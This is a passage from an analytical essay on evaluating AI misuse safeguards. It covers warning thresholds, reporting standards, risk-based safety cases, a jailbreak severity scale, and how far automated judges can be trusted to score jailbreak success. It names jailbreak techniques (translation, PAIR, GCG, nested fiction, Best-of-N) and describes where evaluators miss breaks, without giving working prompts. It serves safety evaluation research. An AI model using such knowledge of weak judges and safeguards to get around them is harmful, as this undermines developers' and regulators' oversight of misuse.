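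The critics propose *intermediate warning levels* instead. Developers would keep the end-state thresholds as red lines and add levels below them, each tied to a bottleneck in the process and to something developers can measure. A level might depend on how quickly people finish a task with the model's help, or on how much experts have to correct the model's plans. The developer would commit in advance to a response at each level. Evidence of partial progress would then be a reason to strengthen safeguards, and the developer would have to justify not doing so.

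Mythos 5.1 would probably have set off a warning like this, given how well the generalists did in the crop-disease exercise. The warning might have changed little for this model, because Anthropic had already extended its safeguards. The main value of a warning level would have been to require that extension. As the critics say, developers currently decide whether to use such safeguards, and a company under commercial pressure could leave them out next time without breaking any rule.

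Warning levels still rely on proxy measurements, and models may soon exceed them all, as they did with the quick biology tests. The developer would then have a permanent warning that no longer distinguished one model from the next. Choosing the bottlenecks also requires expertise that few people have, and the proposal leaves the people who choose them to set the particular levels. Anthropic's marks for "notable" performance, such as the 0.80 on virology tasks, already resemble warning levels, but each would need a stated response.

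A warning level, like a safety buffer, is meant to prompt action before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic found that it couldn't measure its sixfold buffer with confidence. A warning level based on time or expert corrections is more practical because evaluators can observe it.

### Fixing the criteria beforehand

These arguments would be easier to settle if developers published their criteria before running the tests. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to draw up STREAM, an attempt to make that normal. It has 28 criteria for what a report on a chemical or biological benchmark should contain, and a reviewer gives the report 1 point, half a point or none on each.

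Several criteria bear directly on the burden of proof. McCaslin and colleagues want the report to state:

- which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether the developer chose them before the test;
- what evidence would have changed the overall conclusion, and whether the developer registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party;
- how the model's performance might improve over the next few months;
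- how long the safety team had to consider the results before release;
- any notable disagreements over what the results meant.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. The omissions included sample questions, full details of how the evaluators had drawn out the models' abilities, and concrete conditions that would prove the conclusions wrong. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted it to explain how the test results would combine into a higher or lower rating.

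The omissions can hide an alarming result. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI's report showed no progress from o1 to its successor o3 on a virology test, with both scoring 59% when they had to pick a single answer. In the harder format that the test's designers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

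These findings describe three reports written before the standard existed, which Reed and colleagues chose because they were among the most detailed available. All three reviewers had helped write the standard. They have the impression that reports have since become more detailed. STREAM covers only the reporting, so a developer can meet every criterion with a poor test and a mistaken conclusion, as long as it gives readers enough information to see the problem.

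Developers have some reason to resist binding criteria. They weigh many kinds of evidence together, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a threshold that looks clear in advance may not be clear when a model approaches it. Reed and colleagues accept this and suggest that developers register an *indicative* set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk. Developers could later depart from it if they explained why. OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally, so its main change would be to publish them.

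A rule fixed in advance can still be a bad one. In an example answer from STREAM, a hypothetical developer has registered five conditions with the British and American government institutes and will raise a model's risk rating if the model meets any three. One condition is that the model raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points. A model that raised it by 90 points but met no other condition would keep its lower rating. Anyone who read the rule before the evaluation could point out this flaw, and the developer could correct it before it had a result to defend.

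## The view that a risk estimate should replace pass and fail

A developer that fixes its criteria in advance still has to choose what they measure. Testers with enough time can usually break a safeguard, and Anthropic, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If good and bad safeguards both break eventually, a developer learns very little from a criterion based on whether testers can break them. Some evaluators would rather estimate how much effort a break takes, and how much harm is still likely once attackers have to make that effort.

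Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. SC Media reports that a public bounty programme for jailbreaking the model drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but two jailbreaks worked on specific tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and more dual-use (useful to defenders as well as attackers). The 2,000 submissions to a private programme included none, and other outside testers found a handful.

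Fable 5 failed under a rule that counts any break as a failure. The public programme's results can also be expressed as a rate of one break per 500 hours. That is more informative but still crude, because it doesn't show how long the successful testers took or how many real attackers would keep going that long. Anthropic's earlier public challenge came closer to a risk estimate, because the company also estimated how many hours each successful participant had spent.

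### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* is a step-by-step plan for developers. In the AI Security Institute's summary, the developer should:

1. State the requirement, including which attackers it covers and what it assumes. A usage rule against cyberattacks, for example, becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model.
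2. List the safeguards. Some stop the system from giving harmful help, some keep attackers from getting access to it, and some keep the other defences effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, for instance from people who attack the safeguards together or one at a time, from fixed sets of harmful requests, and from automated attacks. Outsiders should collect the evidence or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because a safeguard that is strong enough at release may not withstand a jailbreak invented later.
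5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement. The institute also sees value in showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

A single successful attack would violate the example requirement in step 1, if the requirement is read literally. A developer who expects some attacks to succeed has to say how much misuse the safeguards may let through. The AI Security Institute later worked with researchers from Redwood Research, MATS and MIT on an example safety case to show what thresholds developers could set for a given level of risk.

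### The misuse safety case

The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies this definition to AI. The application and environment matter because a model may be safe behind a company's filters but dangerous once anyone can download it.

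A developer can argue that its model isn't capable enough to help with serious misuse. If tests show that it is, the developer has to argue that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, write out an argument about safeguards for a hypothetical developer. The developer sets a limit, *T*, on the expected harm from its AI assistant, such as a number of deaths a year. To show that the harm stays below *T*, it defends three claims:

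- the assistant can add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular route;
- the safeguards and the developer's procedures keep the risk from that route below *T*;
- the safeguards will stay in place and remain effective.

The developer divides the main claim about safeguards into narrower claims and gives evidence for each, so a reader who rejects one of these claims can see which others depend on it.

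The developer first measures how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm, and well-paid testers try to get them answered. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. A grader scores every response from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the answer from the model without safeguards, so a partial answer counts as a fraction of a fulfilled request.

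On this scale, the partial answer in the five-part example might score 0.6 if the helpful-only model gets all five parts right. But if the helpful-only model makes the same mistake and omission, the answer scores 1, because the safeguard didn't make it any worse. Either way, the ten attempts cover only a short stretch of one tester's curve. The developer would still need to know how long the attempts took and how the tester did on other requests.

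Account bans complicate the measurement, because a tester who keeps losing accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues would let testers continue after an offence that would normally get them banned, but add a time penalty to their record. A separate team would set the penalty by finding out how long it takes to get past the identity checks on new accounts.

The next step is to convert this effort into harm, using what Clymer and colleagues call an *uplift model*. Suppose attackers make *a* attempts a year and each success does damage *D*. Attackers differ in how much time *t* they are willing to invest, and *f(t)* describes that variation. If *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*, the expected harm per year is

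$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

The integral averages the chance of success over patient and impatient attackers. Experts estimate all the inputs, with help from capability tests for the chance of success with an unprotected assistant. The safeguard results then delay that success:

$$p_{\text{safeguarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

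Here *r* is a number of requests, *Q* is the number of requests an attacker can make per day without safeguards, and *E(r)* is the time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards. In a hypothetical example, an attacker who makes 10 requests a day needs 20 days to make 200. If evading the safeguards adds 30 days, the attacker takes 50 days to reach the same chance of success, and someone who quits after 40 days never reaches it. The developer calculates *R* for the safeguarded assistant, subtracts *R* for a world without the assistant, and compares the difference with *T*.

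Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, but they think a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution, for example by hiring testers who are more skilled than the novices they represent. The assumption that attempts are independent is harder to defend, because one person who posts a jailbreak online can make it easier for everyone else.

Testing therefore continues after release. If the tests predict that the risk will exceed *T*, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a case in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated every safeguard. The estimated risk took three months to pass *T*, so a one-month response would have been fast enough. That result depends on their example settings, and they accept that the approach is hard to justify for harms that take only a few requests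 or a few days to cause.

### An invented example

Suppose 200 people a year would try to use a model for a certain serious crime, and the developer has set a limit of three successes a year. All figures here are invented.

| Situation | Give up | Keep trying | Success rate among those who keep trying | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0% | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Safeguards, most people give up | 60% | 80 | 3% | 2.4 |
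| Safeguards, fewer people give up | 30% | 140 | 3% | 4.2 |

Testers broke the safeguards in both of the last two situations, and their results could have been identical. The developer stays within the limit in one situation and exceeds it in the other only because attackers in the first are less patient. At a 3% success rate, at least half of the attackers must give up for the developer to stay within the limit. The verdict also depends on the success rate. If 60% give up but 4% of the others succeed, the expected number of successes is 3.2, which is over the limit.

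Even with an expected number of 2.4, some years may exceed the limit. If the 80 attempts are independent, the chance of four or more successes in a year is about 22%. A developer who wants such years to be rare needs a lower expected number, or a limit that also specifies how often a year may exceed it.

The table counts every success, including any that people would have managed without the model. Clymer and colleagues would subtract those. If one success a year would have happened with ordinary tools, the safeguarded model adds 1.4 a year.

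### Grading jailbreaks by severity

A developer that receives a report of a new jailbreak may have to respond before it can finish a full risk estimate. A dispute in June 2026 showed how disruptive it can be to have no agreed way of grading such reports. Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities, in one case producing code that demonstrated the flaw. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them.

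According to Anthropic, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic considered the jailbreak *minor*, meaning that it unlocked only requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless but which the classifiers block as a precaution. More serious jailbreaks unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of them. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also described this jailbreak as minor at most, but acknowledged very limited knowledge of the specifics. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

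Anthropic then published an early draft of a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with industry partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the idea to CVSS, a standard system for scoring software flaws. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor adds up four scores:

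- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- *Breadth* is how many distinct offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets the level, and the highest totals fall in CJS-4, as IT Brief New Zealand reports. Assessors may then raise the level but never lower it. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if there is no quick fix, or if the jailbreak could be combined with others.

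A jailbreak's level can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, assuming no other tool could, the capability gain would have counted towards the jailbreak's severity. Every scanner detects it now, so the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain and drop to CJS-0.

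This baseline is sensible for judging how much harm one jailbreak adds, but it is a poor measure of the total danger. As other tools improve, a given jailbreak will add less harm, even though attackers have more help available.

Adding the scores is a rough substitute for a risk estimate, which multiplies the harm per attack by the number of attacks. Addition can approximate this if each extra point represents roughly the same proportional increase in danger, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying. But Anthropic describes only the levels as exponential, so the total isn't a measurement of harm.

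In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". This claim concerns only the top level of severity. There could still be jailbreaks at CJS-3, undiscovered critical ones, and serious ones in biology, which the scale doesn't cover. Anthropic made a different claim for Fable 5, that testers had found no universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak would score highly for breadth, but it might still fall short of critical if it were obscure and hard to use. How reassuring either claim is also depends on how hard the testers looked.

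### Guesses, precision and the return of the threshold

Critics can object that the inputs to a risk estimate are guesses, because nobody knows how many people will attempt a rare and terrible crime or how long they will keep trying. Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

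I find that reply persuasive only if the developer shows how the guesses affect the verdict.

A developer could publish the break-even point, which in the invented example is the point at which half of the attackers give up. Experts may be able to agree that the true share who would give up is well above or below half, even if none can say exactly what it is. A developer who uses pass and fail still makes this guess, because releasing a model with an imperfect safeguard assumes that few attackers will get through.

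A developer can also deal with the uncertainty by choosing cautious inputs, but the safety margins multiply. If it doubles its estimates of the number of attackers, the share who persist, their success rate and the damage, the expected harm is 16 times as high. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit.

A limit on expected harm also doesn't count disruption to legitimate users, so a developer could meet it by blocking far too much. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. That figure includes justified blocks, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions interrupted by mistake. A developer would have to report this disruption alongside the risk estimate.

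A precise figure can also hide judgement, because a reader may take 2.4 cases a year for a measurement. Verbal grades avoid that impression but make the reasoning harder to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates a severe and pervasive form of unknown misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, as "very unlikely". The four claims supporting that rating reach only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several independent lines of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them, but a reader can't check the combination without numbers. Anthropic has also raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and an outsider can't tell whether that means twice the risk or ten times. Numbers with ranges and stated sources would show more of the judgement than either words or a single figure.

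The last objection is that a risk estimate still ends in a pass or fail, since 2.4 meets the limit and 4.2 exceeds it. This is true, but the limit now applies to expected harm instead of the number of requests that testers got answered. A regulator or the public can debate how much harm is acceptable without knowing anything about jailbreaks. The developer can also see how close it is to the limit and act before crossing it. This all requires somebody to set the limit and publish it.

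### Missing limits in company frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked for such limits in the safety policies of 12 AI companies. They scored each policy on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

None of the 12 companies scored above 10% for measurable safeguard thresholds, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Some scored higher for describing sufficient safeguards in words. OpenAI scored 75% for naming jailbreak resistance, usage monitoring, and restricting access to trusted users as targets. But no company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic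 losses, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

The companies also offered little evidence that their safeguards were sufficient. None scored above 25% for showing that its measures against misuse met its own thresholds. Only OpenAI and G42 described a process for outsiders to verify this, and both left it optional.

Stelling and colleagues also found clauses that let OpenAI and Anthropic judge their safeguards partly against competitors' practices. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had similarly dangerous models without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. The moving baseline in the jailbreak scale follows the same reasoning, which Stelling and colleagues warn could weaken standards across the industry.

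The review covers written commitments, so a company with good private practices could score badly. The scoring involves judgement and predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy. SaferAI, which produced the review, had also helped G42 write its framework.

A company that adopted the 1% jailbreak limit would still not have set a limit on risk, because the harm from a given success rate depends on how many people try and how long they persist. To use Clymer and colleagues' method, it would also have to publish a value for *T*, the expected harm it is prepared to accept.

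## How much the scoring method changes the result

A limit such as "fewer than 1% of jailbreaks may succeed" means little until the developer says how it scores success. The same attack on the same models can appear almost always effective under one scoring method and almost never effective under another.

### Eight attacks under three scoring methods

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. That makes 150 cases per attack. They scored the results in three ways: by phrase matching, with a classifier trained on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, and with a larger language model, Qwen3 30B, that followed StrongREJECT's marking instructions. These are the average attack success rates over the three models:

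| Attack | Phrase matching | Classifier | StrongREJECT rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG (computer-optimised suffix) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search for prompts) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
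| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of compliance | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The rank correlation between phrase matching and the rubric is about −0.45, and the translation attack ranks first under one and last under the other. Eight attacks are too few to rely much on that figure, but a team that used phrase matching to choose attacks for closer study might have done better choosing at random. Models seem easier to rank than attacks, as they were for Helm and colleagues, and Vicuna did worst under all three methods here.

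Translation scores low under the rubric because most of the responses that Nguyen and colleagues inspected only translated the request back into English. StrongREJECT instructs the judge to treat a response with no specific, helpful information as a refusal, which scores zero, and to give the higher mark when in doubt. An overly strict judge is therefore unlikely to explain the 2.7%.

The classifier's results are harder to explain. It passed most of the translation responses but counted no successes in 150 DeepInception cases, where the rubric counted 56. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it may handle stories or foreign text differently, or that it may use a different definition of success.

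The three methods therefore don't form a scale from lenient to strict, and even phrase matching isn't always the most lenient. For persuasion attacks on Vicuna, phrase matching counted 46 of 50 requests as successes, while the rubric counted all 50. For each of the other four requests, every response contained a refusal phrase, but the judge still found at least one response useful.

The study has several weaknesses:

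- The models are small, and two of them date from 2023.
- Nobody labelled the responses independently, so the study can't say how often each method was wrong.
- Qwen3 30B had written the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR's search, so it was marking attacks it had helped to make. That might have favoured persuasion, though PAIR came only sixth under the rubric.
- The records don't fully specify which responses each method received. The classifier saw one response per request, chosen by another model, while the rubric judge marked them all and kept the highest score. Some of the gap between those two columns may come from this.
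- Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment once and claim no statistical significance. GCG's lead over rewriting under the rubric amounts to six cases in 150.

None of this could plausibly explain a gap of 93 percentage points on translation, especially since the inspected responses support the lower figure. The order in the middle of the table is much less certain.

### Six judges compared with human labels

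Mu compared six judges with human labels on two sets of responses. JailbreakQR has 400 responses, which Chu and colleagues labelled for JADES, and JailMeter-Eva has 330, which Huang and colleagues labelled for JailMeter. The six judges were JADES, JailMeter, StrongREJECT, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar. In JailbreakBench, a language model gives a single overall verdict. In JailbreakRadar, it checks whether the response adds something of substance, supplies or offers some of the requested information, and stays on the subject. All but HarmBench ran on the same language model, so differences among the other five should come mainly from their methods.

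JADES did best on both sets. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of JailbreakQR and 95.2% of JailMeter-Eva, and it wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. StrongREJECT matched the labels on 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench matched them on 88.3% of JailbreakQR.

Accuracy and attack success rate can both make a judge look more reliable than it is. Only 73 of the 330 responses in JailMeter-Eva were successes, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the responses it flagged were failures. Its scores imply 30 false positives and 18 missed successes. These errors partly cancel out, so the judge would report an attack success rate of about 26%, close to the labellers' 22%, despite getting 48 verdicts wrong.

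The labels also contain errors. On JailbreakQR, the labellers' agreement score (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may therefore be labelling mistakes. Mu gives no agreement score for JailMeter-Eva. Each set also came from a team promoting its own judge, although JADES beat JailMeter on the JailMeter team's own set.

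A larger problem is that Mu had to reduce JailbreakQR's three labels to two, and counted "partially successful" as success. That settles by definition the question of whether a partial answer is a breach. In Chu and colleagues' labels, 138 of the 400 responses were partial successes and 117 were full ones. Suppose an evaluator counted only the full ones. A judge that matched Mu's version of the labels perfectly would then be wrong on all 138 partial answers. Its accuracy would drop from 100% to 65.5% and its false positive rate would rise from zero to 49%, with every verdict unchanged. (Mu's accuracy figures fit a set with about 210 successes better than one with 255, so the two papers may not have used identical labels.)

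JailMeter-Eva follows the opposite rule, since Huang and colleagues treat an incomplete answer as a failed attack. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with a lenient standard on one set and a strict one on the other. JADES counts any answer scoring above 0.25 as a successful attack, so it would probably have done badly on JailMeter-Eva if the set contained many half-complete answers. Its 95.2% accuracy suggests there were few, which makes the result weak evidence of how well JADES handles the cases evaluators disagree about.

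### What makes two rates comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if both are valid measures of the same quantity. In their medical analogy, if 65% of patients on a new treatment survive two years and 40% on the old treatment survive three, nobody can conclude that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part.

Two jailbreak success rates measure the same quantity only if they use the same criterion for success, the same kind of requests, the same conditions for the attacker and the same way of combining attempts. Studies often compare rates that differ in one or more of these. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it gave its own method 392 responses per request and the rival only one.

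When Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) assembled published attacks for a shared benchmark in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, they couldn't always reproduce the success rates in the original papers. One reason was that "success" could mean the absence of a refusal, a substantive attempt at an answer, or an answer that achieved the harmful purpose. They also note that newer models may resist attacks that worked on older ones, so different definitions of success don't explain every gap.

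A comparison can be invalid even when the procedure is identical. If a developer trains its next model on a benchmark's questions, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing. Evaluators may also need different procedures to measure the same concept, such as toxic speech in English and French.

Comparisons between types of harm have a similar problem. A model may have a higher attack success rate on adult content than on crime only because the adult-content questions were easier to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in the other. Comparing the two rates would be sound if both sets of requests were drawn from what real users ask, but the result would then describe ordinary use rather than an underlying weakness in the model.

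### Harmful requests that break no policy

An evaluator can also get an invalid rate by asking the wrong questions. The political prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed were among 160 written for a study of 17 jailbreak methods. All 160 were meant to break AI companies' usage policies. Even with no jailbreak, success rates in the study ranged from 31% for Llama 2 to 52% for Vicuna, and reached 80% to 94% in some categories. One of those categories, adult content, included a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model could answer without obviously doing anything wrong.

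The study also reported success rates above 80% for political prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political campaigning. Chouldechova and colleagues compared each of the ten prompts with the policy probably in force at the time, which banned, among other things, campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. Most of the seven borderline prompts began with "Can you", so they could be read as questions about what the model could do. When asked for persuasive scripts for phoning constituents, Llama 3 produced a template so generic that they doubted it could be called persuasive. Llama 3 refused the one prompt that clearly called for a violation, which was about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

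Even a judge that perfectly detected whether the model had answered would report a high rate, and that rate would still be a poor measure of policy violations. The evaluator therefore has to check the requests against the policy before running the test.

The same prompts may have affected Mu's comparison. JailbreakQR takes its 260 questions from JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar (the later name of the 17-method study), so some of its "successes" may be answers to questions that break no policy. Mu could still measure how well the judges agree with the labellers, but any claim that the labels identify harm would be weaker.

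### How judge errors change the rate

Even with suitable requests and an agreed criterion, the judge will make mistakes. Let *a* be the true attack success rate. The judge's *true positive rate*, TPR, is the share of real successes that it flags, and its *false positive rate*, FPR, is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Real successes contribute TPR × *a* to the measured rate. Failures make up the remaining 1 − *a* of the cases and contribute FPR × (1 − *a*). On average, then,

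$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \times a + \text{FPR} \times (1 - a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, attacks really succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Only the mix of errors differs. Their figures imply these rates:

| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Measured rate |
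|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.38 + 0.08 = 46% |
| System B | 50% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 60% |

A regulator with a limit of 55% would approve system A and reject system B. The judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it is the same on both systems. The regulator would need the judge's two error rates on each system.

Real judges seem to err more on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak paper whose judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. In the same paper, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Chouldechova and colleagues see this reversal as a clear sign of invalid measurement. At least one of the rankings is a poor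 guide to whatever the paper meant by success, but the reversal doesn't show which one.

### Correcting a measured rate

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

$$a = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and recommends estimating both error rates from a sample that people have labelled.

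Take the 5.8% false positive rate that Mu found for JADES, and a true positive rate of 0.90, which is about what Mu's other figures imply. If the judge reports that 10% of attacks succeeded, the estimate is

$$a = \frac{0.10 - 0.058}{0.90 - 0.058} \approx 0.05$$

Of 1,000 attacks, 50 succeed, and the judge flags 45 of them as successes. It also flags about 55 of the 950 failed attacks, so more than half of its flags are wrong. The measured success rate is therefore about 10%, twice the true rate of 5%.

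| Measured rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 5.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 16.9% |
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 80% | 88.1% |

This judge overstates rates below about 37% and understates rates above that. Low rates matter most to a developer with good safeguards, and at low rates nearly all the judge's alarms could be false. Even a perfect safeguard would on average score 5.8% with this judge and fail a 1% limit.

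The correction also depends heavily on estimated error rates. The 5.8% comes from fewer than 200 failed attacks, so the real figure could plausibly be 3% or 10%. A measured success rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate of 8% if the error rate is 3%, or zero if it is 10%. The corrected figure of 5% replaces a biased number with a very uncertain one, so evaluators should report the range as well.

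A poor judge increases the uncertainty. The correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together, because it divides by the difference between them, which is then near zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes TPR is higher than FPR, meaning the judge does better than guessing.

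A measured failure rate of zero may only mean that the judge misses failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught roughly a fifth of the failure patterns in customer-transaction agents, and concluded that a measured rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. If such labels showed that a judge caught 20% of successful attacks, and the judge flagged none of 1,000 independent attacks, the true success rate would probably be below about 1.5%. If the judge caught every successful attack, the limit would be 0.3%.

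### Error rates from one test may not fit another

An evaluator who uses Mu's figures for JADES assumes that the judge makes the same errors on new models and attacks. A similar assumption fails for the MLCommons benchmark. In a labelled sample, its panel of automated judges disagreed with human labels on 37.9% of the safe responses and 16.4% of the hazardous ones. If those error rates held throughout the benchmark, the panel would flag about 37.9% of responses even from a perfectly safe model. Yet Maple and colleagues report unsafe-response rates of only 11.08% without an attack and 18.65% with one, and correcting these for the panel's errors would give negative rates. The labelled sample was presumably harder to judge than the benchmark as a whole, so its error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark's results.

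*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on responses from four models under five attacks. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unmodified requests to 58% on those from a larger Gemma model.

Those figures are very different from the 88.3% that Mu found for the same classifier, but the two papers tested it on very different material. In "A Coin Flip for Safety", people labelled only responses that another judge, a trained version of StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. That removed most of the plain refusals, which almost any judge gets right. The result is a strong reason to distrust judges on difficult responses, but it doesn't show that they are close to guessing across a whole test.

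The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones, but it lists the percentages as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, the reverse of what those counts give. The counts fit the paper's other statistics better. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the responses that the first judge flagged were harmless.

To correct for the judge's errors, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, the correction moved an attack called Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1% per response would wrongly record a success on 39.5% of requests after 50 independent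 failed attempts at each. An evaluator who counts the best of many attempts therefore has to measure the judge's errors on whole series of attempts as well as on single responses.

Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but can't restore successes the judge missed, because nobody labelled the responses it passed. The corrected rates may therefore be too low, by an unknown amount that could differ between attacks.

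A safer approach is for people to label a random sample of responses from the test being corrected, including responses the judge passed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method that starts from the human-labelled rate in such a sample and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the rest. In its simplest form, if people label 6% of the sample as successes, and the judge labels 11% of the sample and 10% of the full test as successes, the estimate is 6% − 1% = 5%. This avoids using error rates from another model, but each test needs new human labels, and the sample may have to be large if successes are rare.

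### A different criterion or a mistaken judge

Two judges can disagree because one of them has made a mistake or because they are applying different rules. In the five-part example, if one judge thinks four parts of the partial answer are correct and another thinks three are, at least one is mistaken, and an expert could find out which by checking the answer. If both see three correct parts but only one considers three enough for a breach, they disagree about the criterion. More accurate marking won't settle that, so the evaluator has to decide how much help counts as a breach.

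More labels don't always help, because labellers also need a criterion. The labellers for "A Coin Flip for Safety" judged whether the model was trying to comply, and counted partial compliance as harmful even if the content was wrong. StrongREJECT scores how specific and convincing an answer is. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between them, but it probably doesn't explain most of the false alarms, since labellers who count partial and incorrect answers as harmful should find more harmful responses.

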